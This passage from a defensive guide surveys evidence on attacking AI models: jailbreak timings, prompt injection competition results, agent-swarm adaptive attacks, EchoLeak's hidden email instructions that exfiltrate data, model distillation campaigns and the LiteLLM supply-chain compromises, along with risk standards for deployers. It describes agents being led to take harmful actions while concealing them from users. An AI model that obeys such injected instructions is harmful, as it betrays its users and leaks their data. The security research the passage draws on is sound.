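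The 40-fold figure compares only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI offers them as an example. The expert broke the first system with a vulnerability that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the second. Part of the gap is therefore the extra effort of devising a method rather than looking one up.

Luck may also have played a part. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and a break was equally likely in any minute of searching, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one comparison out of 41. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 200.

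Progress was much slower elsewhere. Even among very recent systems, AISI found that some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak on topics other than biological misuse, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models were especially hard to defend.

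A model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in exam scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences. The appliance company therefore can't assume that a model with high exam scores, or with strong protection against biological misuse, will resist a fraudulent refund request.

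### Whether the trend held in 2026

It is unclear whether jailbreaks kept getting harder to find. AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions, but by November 2026 its blog listed no second one.

In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This complicates using expert hours to measure the effort a break takes, because an automated attack may need very little of an expert's time even if it needs a great many attempts.

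In Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 tests of Anthropic's newer classifiers, the one high-risk break took 30 hours to find, which suggests that jailbreaks are getting harder. But Anthropic used different testers and questions from AISI, and its own definition of a serious break, so the increase from 7 hours to 30 does not establish a trend.

AISI also depends on developers for early access to their models. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. AISI tested the next version before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A consistent record of how much effort a break takes would require the same kind of test on each major release.

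### What thousands of competitors found

Public competitions measure effort on a much larger scale. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one in March and April 2025, sponsored by AISI and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the results. Competitors tried to make agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could talk to an agent directly or hide instructions in data it read.

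*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition that allowed only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

| | 2025 competition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
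| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | about 29 | about 31 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Attempts per success were almost the same in both competitions, but security may still have changed, because the second competition tested newer models on different tasks and also required competitors to hide the attack. Prize money came to about $3 per success in the first competition and $5 in the second. These figures are poor estimates of the cost of a break because they leave out the value of the competitors' time.

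In the 2025 competition, attackers got every model to break every type of rule at least once. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. The higher rate for hidden instructions is worrying for the appliance company, because its assistant reads mail from strangers.

The average also covers large differences between models. In the successor, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (about once in 12 attempts) and 0.5% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (once in 200). Competitors broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results, and Opus in 13 of them.

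Unlike a stranger writing to the company, competitors could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as a forecast of real attacks.

### Reusing a successful attack

A few skilled people can have a large effect on the results. One competitor in the successor competition submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against two of the models rose sharply when competitors discovered templates like the one behind these attacks.

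Attacks that beat the most robust models also transferred best to other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks a strong model may therefore be able to break weaker ones with little extra effort.

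Zou and colleagues measured how many attacks someone needs to try if they already have a collection of successful ones. They replayed 4,700 attacks selected from the 2025 competition on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. A single attack was enough to make a model break 20% to 60% of the types of rule, and ten were enough to break nearly all of them on most models. These counts leave out the roughly 1.7 million failed attempts in the competition that produced the collection.

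Gray Swan has kept running the contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the prompt injection competition up to August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest against agents in the form companies deploy them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for Gray Swan's October relaunch.

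### Success rates in developers' own reports

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Some give the attack success rate after several attempts, which is much more useful than the rate after one. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relays figures that Anthropic reported for its own models and a competitor's on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

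Gray Swan also publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it says it funds independently. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports some of the tracker's results. The two sets of tests may differ, so small gaps between their results mean little.

| Model | Chance of a break within 15 attacks | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
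| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reports prompt injection test results that are all about as good as Opus 5's or better.

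OpenAI's own figures make GPT-5.6 Sol look far safer than Anthropic's do. OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and uses its attacks to train OpenAI's products. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent tries would have about a 0.7% chance of a break, compared with 20% in Anthropic's table.

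Both figures could be accurate. Anthropic's figure covers instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, while OpenAI's covers instructions sent to the model directly. OpenAI had also trained the model against GPT-Red, which exposed it to attacks of the kind used in the test. A buyer should want results from attackers the developer did not train the model against, and preferably from testers the developer did not choose.

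### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose one hostile email has a probability p of fooling the appliance company's assistant. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If every attempt is independent, the chance that k emails all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a p of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of success. The table shows how quickly small probabilities grow:

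| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Cutting the success rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore gives the company about ten times as many chances to notice the attacker, which helps if someone is watching for failed attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It often overestimates the chance of a break because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on two of 100 tasks and never on the other 98, for an average success rate of 1%. After 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task, the chance of a break is about 2%, whereas the formula gives 63%.

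Anthropic's results fit this explanation. Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time after one attempt, so the formula predicts about 3% after 15, but the reported figure was 2.0%. Attacks on Opus 4.5 in the competition were similarly uneven, succeeding in 13 scenarios and failing in the other 24.

The formula also gives too high a number when an attacker keeps repeating one idea. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study of two automated attack tools, including PISmith, which broke many defences in Yin and colleagues' experiments. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks and the other tool found 4,282. When researchers retrained a model on each collection, new attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the model trained on the other tool's attacks in up to 11. The researchers attribute this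 to many of PISmith's attacks being the same trick in new words. If a model resists that trick once, a reworded copy will probably fail too.

Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who studies each failure may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the formula gives too low a number. The number is also too low for an attacker who tries many companies and concentrates on the weakest, because the average success rate does not apply to the target he chooses.

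Directly measuring how often attackers succeed within 100 attempts is safer than calculating it from their success rate on a single attempt. The test should let the attacker see and do whatever a real one could, including changing tactics after each failure.

### Stronger attackers

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Google DeepMind, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They say human red teaming is close to its limit on some models. Attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

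They then built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of the 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Each agent could test 20 injections, for a total of 320 per scenario.

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model tested. When the attacking agents also ran on Argon, it remained unbroken in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66% after the full 320. If attempts had been independent and all scenarios equally hard, the break rate would have grown from 13% after 150 attempts to about 26% after 320. The actual rate was 34%, which suggests that the attackers were learning, although chance could explain some of the difference in a test of this size.

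The effort needed for a break depends on the attacker's tools as well as the defence, and the choice of attacker made a large difference here. When the agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker model, they almost never broke Argon within 150 attempts. Testers who used only that model might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

These results do not predict how often criminals would succeed, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the separate defences that normally surround Gemini models. They also chose mostly harmless actions, so a model got no help from recognising that an action was dangerous. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo tasks, they left those defences on and limited the attacker to 25 attempts. A version of the swarm running on an open-weight model beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of the tasks.

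### When testers find nothing

A failed search gives only a lower bound on the effort that a particular tester would need to break a system. If a tester spends 40 hours on the appliance company's assistant without success, the company knows that this tester would need more than 40 hours. Someone with more skill, better tools or inside knowledge might break it in two hours.

Failed attempts are just as easy to misread. As a rule of thumb, if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%. After 300 failures, the company therefore cannot rule out a success rate of 1%, which would give a fraudster with 100 attempts a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

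The same caution applies to Anthropic's result for Opus 5. According to The Space Lab, no attack on the model succeeded in 129 web browsing scenarios when Anthropic turned on extra safeguards. If those scenarios were a random sample of the agent's work, the attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result also doesn't cover attackers who use methods the test left out.

The tester's skill matters so much that two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. In OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. Access can also matter. A tester who can read a model's reasoning has an advantage over an attacker who can't, but a tester limited to one account may be at a disadvantage compared with a criminal who has thousands.

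### What the next attacker pays

Suppose breaking the appliance company's assistant takes 7 hours of work by an expert who charges $150 an hour. The attack costs $1,050, slightly more than the $1,000 that a fraudster with 20 real orders could take under the company's refund limits. If the expert needed only 10 minutes, the attack would cost $25 and the fraudster could make a large profit.

Even the 7-hour attack would be worth an attacker's time once someone else had posted the method online. AISI's 10-minute break was quick because the expert began with a vulnerability that was already public. A test report that gives only how long the first break took leaves out how easily others could reuse it and how long the developer would take to stop them.

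## Incidents, observed attacks and surveys

An expert may be able to break the appliance company's assistant in seven hours, but that doesn't mean anyone will try. Evidence from outside the laboratory includes demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm, which news reports often mix up. If a researcher shows that a hostile email can trigger a refund, that is a demonstration. If strangers send 50 such emails, those are attempts, whether or not they work. Harm is confirmed only when the company or an investigator establishes that money or data was taken.

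### Hidden instructions on public web pages

Outsiders can rarely count attempted attacks because most of the evidence is in private mailboxes and server logs. Attacks placed on public web pages are an exception. Google searched such pages for prompt injections and published the results on 23 April 2026 (date from Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*).

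Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering 2 to 3 billion web pages. The archive consists mostly of static pages in English, including blogs and forums, and leaves out most social media. Google first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI", then used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and finally had people review the results. Most of the early matches were false alarms from research papers and security articles that discussed prompt injection.

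Many of the real injections were not malicious. Some were prank instructions to change an AI system's tone, and some were requests to add useful context to a summary. Others were attempts to make the system recommend a particular business or to keep it away from the site. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading.

Google found a small number of injections that tried to steal data, and several that tried to damage the reader's computer, for example by deleting all its files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

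Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute number, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also did not give the share of pages that were malicious, or say whether it had adjusted for the size of each snapshot. A larger snapshot in February could explain part of the rise.

The study counted attempts but did not test whether any worked. Its phrase search could also miss attempts that used unusual wording. The larger gap for the appliance company is that the study did not cover email, which is how a fraudster would reach the company's assistant.

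### Development: the LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI services. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and other credentials. TeamPCP, a criminal group, claimed responsibility for the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their release process. This exposed a token for publishing new versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index where programmers download Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

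This was an ordinary software compromise. The attackers did not poison training data or change any model's parameters. If the appliance company had installed one of these versions, its assistant might have answered customers as usual while a thief used its passwords to open the order database.

Accounts of the attack's length differ. LiteLLM said the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. The download figures fit the longer period better, because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions, there would have been only about 68,000 in 40 minutes.

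Downloads far outnumber victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked the 433,909 files in an archive of stolen material to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK, another security firm, counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations. It stressed that exposure did not prove a break-in, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*.

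Most of these organisations were probably exposed through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar, also a security firm, found that 95% of them appeared in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM packages came out, because the attackers had already spent days collecting credentials through Trivy. LiteLLM could have been the first to expose the remaining 125 or so. None of these firms reported how many organisations use LiteLLM, so their counts do not show what share of users the attack affected.

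Incident databases can make such figures look more certain than they are. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, describes the attack as "impacting" over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The second number seems to be Hudson Rock's count of files. The entry classifies the event as an "AI Incident" because it "caused or could cause significant harm". Counting entries in this database to measure attacks on models would therefore include ordinary software compromises and harm that may not have happened.

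At least one company confirmed a breach. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was a victim of a security incident linked to LiteLLM. The breach may have exposed company and user data. Reports that it also exposed AI developers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed.

LiteLLM suffered its second supply chain attack of the year on 21 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), attackers apparently used stolen tokens to control the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They used one account to change the release process, another to approve the malicious release, and the third to delete records of their actions. Requiring a second person's approval did not help, because the attackers controlled both accounts.

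LiteLLM believes the attackers found the tokens in the logs of its internal copy of the software, which was open to the internet. LiteLLM had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, include users' GitHub tokens in some responses. A company that logs such responses also logs the tokens.

PyPI recommends waiting a few days before installing a new version. In both attacks, the malicious package was on PyPI for less than three hours, so a three-day delay would have protected the appliance company. The delay would also hold back urgent security fixes, so the company would need a way to exempt them.

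### Deployment: copying models through their interfaces

AI developers report that rivals copy their models by collecting the models' answers and training on them, a technique called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

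| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Working as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which would take a week under the earlier example's limit of 100 messages a day. Anthropic says one reseller of access managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

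Anthropic looked for coordinated behaviour instead of judging each prompt separately. A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of linked accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's release.

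Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. For Moonshot, the metadata matched public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because the three laboratories are its competitors and it uses the campaigns in its post to argue for limits on their access to advanced chips.

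The number of exchanges is more credible than any estimate of the damage, because Anthropic can count its own traffic. Anthropic claims that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Testing this would require comparing models trained with and without Claude's answers, and Anthropic reports no such comparison.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a smaller case eleven days earlier. Someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to make it reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only as a summary. The prompts covered many tasks in languages other than English, which suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in those languages. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

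Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. The report does play down the danger to ordinary users, saying that copying mainly threatens companies that build models or sell access to them.

Google's threat analysts also said they had seen no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed hackers and propaganda groups they track. Those groups used Gemini for other work, including researching targets and writing malicious software. This is useful evidence that well-resourced attackers had not made attacking AI models a priority. But it covers only the groups Google tracks and the attacks it could see, which would probably exclude a fraudster writing to an appliance company.

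### Use: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email, the instructions could make it send private information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Aim Labs, which found the flaw, reports in *EchoLeak* that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. The attack also got past several of the filters meant to stop such attacks. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

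GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. NIST scored it 7.5 in its vulnerability database, partly because it did not count effects beyond Copilot itself. Both scores measure how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, not whether one took place.

No one is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. An assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none", an entry still in the record in November 2026. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also reports no exploitation outside research. Aim Labs says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

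EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration on a real product, and it is more realistic than a benchmark test because it worked against the protections Microsoft had installed. Microsoft's assurance is better evidence than a lack of complaints, since the company ran the service and knew what the attack looked like. But outsiders cannot check Microsoft's logs, and a victim might have noticed nothing in the about four months between the report and the fix.

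Microsoft could fix the flaw for everyone at once because Copilot runs on its own servers. *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft's notice about another flaw that could make Copilot disclose information, says that the company has already fixed the problem and that customers need to do nothing. If the appliance company runs its own assistant, it has to find and fix such flaws itself.

### Why known harm may lag behind laboratory results

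Researchers break most defences they test, but confirmed harm from attacks on models themselves is hard to find. One explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue this in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, which includes the phishing study from the opening section, where simple image edits got past a detector.

The LiteLLM attackers also took an easier route. A stolen cloud key can be useful within minutes, whereas someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them and train a model, and may never learn whether the backdoor worked. Model copying is an exception, apparently common because attackers can buy access to the model and use its answers immediately.

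Google gives a similar explanation for the crude injections it found. Prompt injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and AI systems often could not carry out a harmful action reliably even when an attacker had deceived them. Google expects more attacks, and better ones, because AI systems can now do more and attackers can use AI to automate their work. This is a forecast, but the reasoning is sound, since the appliance company's assistant, for example, became worth attacking once it could issue refunds.

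Victims may also fail to notice attacks. According to the security firm Trend Micro, the compromised March version of LiteLLM was discovered because a programming mistake made the malware start so many copies of itself that it crashed a machine. Without that mistake, it might have kept stealing passwords for much longer. Attacks on models can be even harder to notice, because a manipulated assistant may produce a normal-looking reply. Membership inference leaves only a series of ordinary questions in the logs.

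Companies that notice a breach may not disclose it. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) describes Mercor's statement, made eight days after the malicious packages appeared, as the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. In that statement, Mercor called itself one of thousands of affected companies, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Some of the others may still have been investigating, or may have found that the thieves never used the stolen passwords.

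Incentives also affect which attacks victims disclose. An AI developer that accuses a rival of copying its model may win sympathy or political support. A shop that admits its assistant gave away refunds looks careless and may attract more fraudsters. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent model copying compared with successful prompt injections against small companies.

Most successful attacks could go unreported. Suppose 1,000 companies run mail assistants and each has a 2% chance of a successful injection in a year, which gives an average of 20 successful attacks. If victims noticed one in ten and reported one in five of those, the public would hear of 0.4 attacks a year on average, and of none in most years.

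These numbers are invented, and the true number of attacks could be far lower. Google's study did not depend on victims noticing or reporting attacks, and it still found few sophisticated ones. This suggests that a lack of skilled attackers explains at least part of the gap on the public web. No comparable count exists for email, so the appliance company cannot tell how far the same explanation applies to its mailbox.

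### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach companies that have never published an incident. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Staff at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Asked which attack would affect their organisation most, interviewees most often named poisoning. That answer reflects their fears and is not evidence of actual poisoning attacks.

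For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about their concerns and any attacks they had experienced. They found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had faced an attack. Organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become targets, had more defences. Both studies came before companies widely connected language models to mailboxes and other tools, so they are mainly of historical interest.

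For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, the World Economic Forum asks business and security leaders whether their organisation has a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. In the 2025 edition, 37% said yes. For the 2026 edition, the Forum surveyed 804 leaders in 92 countries, and 64% said yes, including 40% whose organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assessed them only once.

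The increase is large enough to suggest a real change in practice, but the Forum did not survey a random sample of companies or follow the same group from year to year. The question also does not measure the quality of the assessment. The appliance company could truthfully answer yes if it hired a tester to attack its assistant for a week, or if a manager read the supplier's brochure and signed a form.

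In the 2026 edition, 87% of respondents also said that the risk from AI vulnerabilities had grown over the past year. They could have been responding to news coverage, a supplier's warning or an actual attack. To estimate an attack rate, a survey would have to define an attack and ask each company how many it had detected in a fixed period, how many systems it ran and how closely it monitored them. Even then, a company that kept no logs could report zero attacks because it had detected none.

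## How a deployer can assess the risk that remains

The appliance company has to estimate for itself how likely it is that someone will successfully attack its mail assistant next year, because it can't get that figure from any survey or incident database. It has to base the estimate on what the assistant can do, what evidence its suppliers can provide and what its own testers find. Standards and laws call for companies to assess such risks, but mostly leave them to decide how much risk to accept.

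### What the standards and the law ask for

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out what could go wrong), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). Neither the framework nor Vassilev and colleagues' NIST guidance on attacks prescribes how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

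NIST's more detailed security guidance is unfinished. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a project to adapt the agency's standard security controls to AI, including agents that work alone or in groups. The title says "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". By late October, NIST had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive systems, but no draft for agents. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency is still reviewing comments on a separate draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI.

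In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to assess the risks before deploying an agent, and to start or resume using it only when leadership is satisfied. The practices focus on agents that misbehave without anyone telling them to. Their definition of a "control incident" would not cover a refund that an attacker obtained through prompt injection, so the appliance company would need to record such attacks separately.

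*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, from the European standards body ETSI, began as a technical specification (TS 104 223) in April 2025 and became a European standard (EN 304 223) that December. It requires ("shall") an organisation that deploys an AI system to analyse the threats, limit the system's permissions to what it needs, and test the system before deployment. It recommends ("should") using independent testers with relevant skills. The standard does not specify how strong the testers' attacks must be, so a company could probably meet the testing requirement with a static test.

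Under this standard, the appliance company has the duties of an operator because it runs the assistant, and those of a developer because it fine-tuned the model. As a developer, it also has to document its system and pass on security updates.

ETSI tells operators to choose controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", taking account of cost. It adds that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite these controls, but does not say what level is acceptable.

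The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most relevant articles apply only to "high-risk" systems. As adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires suppliers of these systems to manage risk throughout the system's life and to reduce it until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

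These duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product safety laws, such as those in medical devices.

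Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. A hospital that buys an older system in 2029 therefore can't assume that its supplier had to meet Article 15. The amendments also allow some systems to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the conditions of a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

| Source | Legal force | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
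|---|---|---|
| NIST's risk management framework | Voluntary | The organisation |
| ETSI's baseline requirements | Voluntary standard | The operator, according to its own risk tolerance |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Binding on suppliers of high-risk systems | The supplier, which must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on suppliers of high-risk systems | No fixed level, only an "appropriate" one |
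| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding on deployers of high-risk systems | No level given |

None of them gives a number, and an assistant that answers questions about ovens is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the appliance company has to set its own limit.

### Start with the worst outcomes

Suppose the company's sales department wants a more powerful assistant than the one in earlier examples. It would search every customer's records, issue refunds of any size and send email from the company's address without approval. The company must decide whether to allow this. The figures in the rest of this example are invented to show the method.

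The company should first list the worst things the assistant's permissions allow, then consider how likely they are. For the list, David C of the NCSC advises assuming that a successful prompt injection gives the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools.

| Permission | Worst outcome | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search all customer records | An attacker copies the whole database | No |
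| Issue refunds of any size | An attacker empties the refund account | Partly, if the bank acts quickly |
| Send email without approval | Every customer gets a fraudulent message from the company's real address | No |

This list is useful for more than prompt injection, because a backdoor in the base model could misuse the same permissions. The company can therefore work out what an attacker could do without knowing how the attacker gained control. The list must also include the passwords held by the software around the model. An attack like the one on LiteLLM steals these directly, and a thief with the database password can bypass every limit on the assistant.

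The company then writes a threat model for each outcome it cares about. For refunds, the attacker might be a fraudster who knows which base model and filter the company uses, can send 20 emails in an hour and sees only the replies. For the customer database, it might be a criminal group with more time and money. A third threat model might cover someone who tries to find out whether a particular complaint was in the training data. That attack uses no tools, so limiting the assistant's actions would not stop it.

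### Grade the supplier's evidence

If a supplier says its filter "stops 99% of prompt injections", the company should find out what kind of evidence supports the claim.

| Grade | Example | What the company can conclude | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Analysis of the payment software shows that no refund can exceed $50 | The limit holds for every possible email | A second route to the payment system that the proof left out |
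| Adaptive test | Testers who studied the filter failed to beat it in 40 hours | An attack probably takes similar testers more than a few hours | A more skilled attacker, or a published method |
| Static test | The filter caught 990 of 1,000 published attacks | The filter stops many people who copy old attacks | New wording |
| Assertion | A brochure promises "enterprise-grade protection" | Almost nothing | |

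The 99% claim probably comes from a static test. Several filters that did well in static tests failed against attackers who adapted to them, so the company should not enter 1% as the chance that a determined attacker gets through.

Higher-grade evidence is better only if it covers the company's threat model. Even a modest adaptive test of the mail assistant is more useful than a proof that an image classifier resists faint changes to pixels, because that proof does not apply to email.

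The company can ask the supplier which version it tested, whether the attackers knew how the filter worked, how many tries they had and what counted as a success. It also needs to know how often the filter blocked honest customers. ETSI says developers should share test findings with operators and must disclose threats they can't resolve. The company should be suspicious if a supplier says its language model has no unresolved threats when the model reads strangers' email. David C advises buyers to be wary of any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

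### Test the whole system

The company next hires testers to attack a copy of the whole system, with the same filter, model and tools, and the same employees checking flagged messages. The copy contains fictional customers, so a successful attack harms nobody. Testing each part alone would miss attacks that exploit how the parts work together. For example, the filter might see only the text of an email, while the model also reads the attachment.

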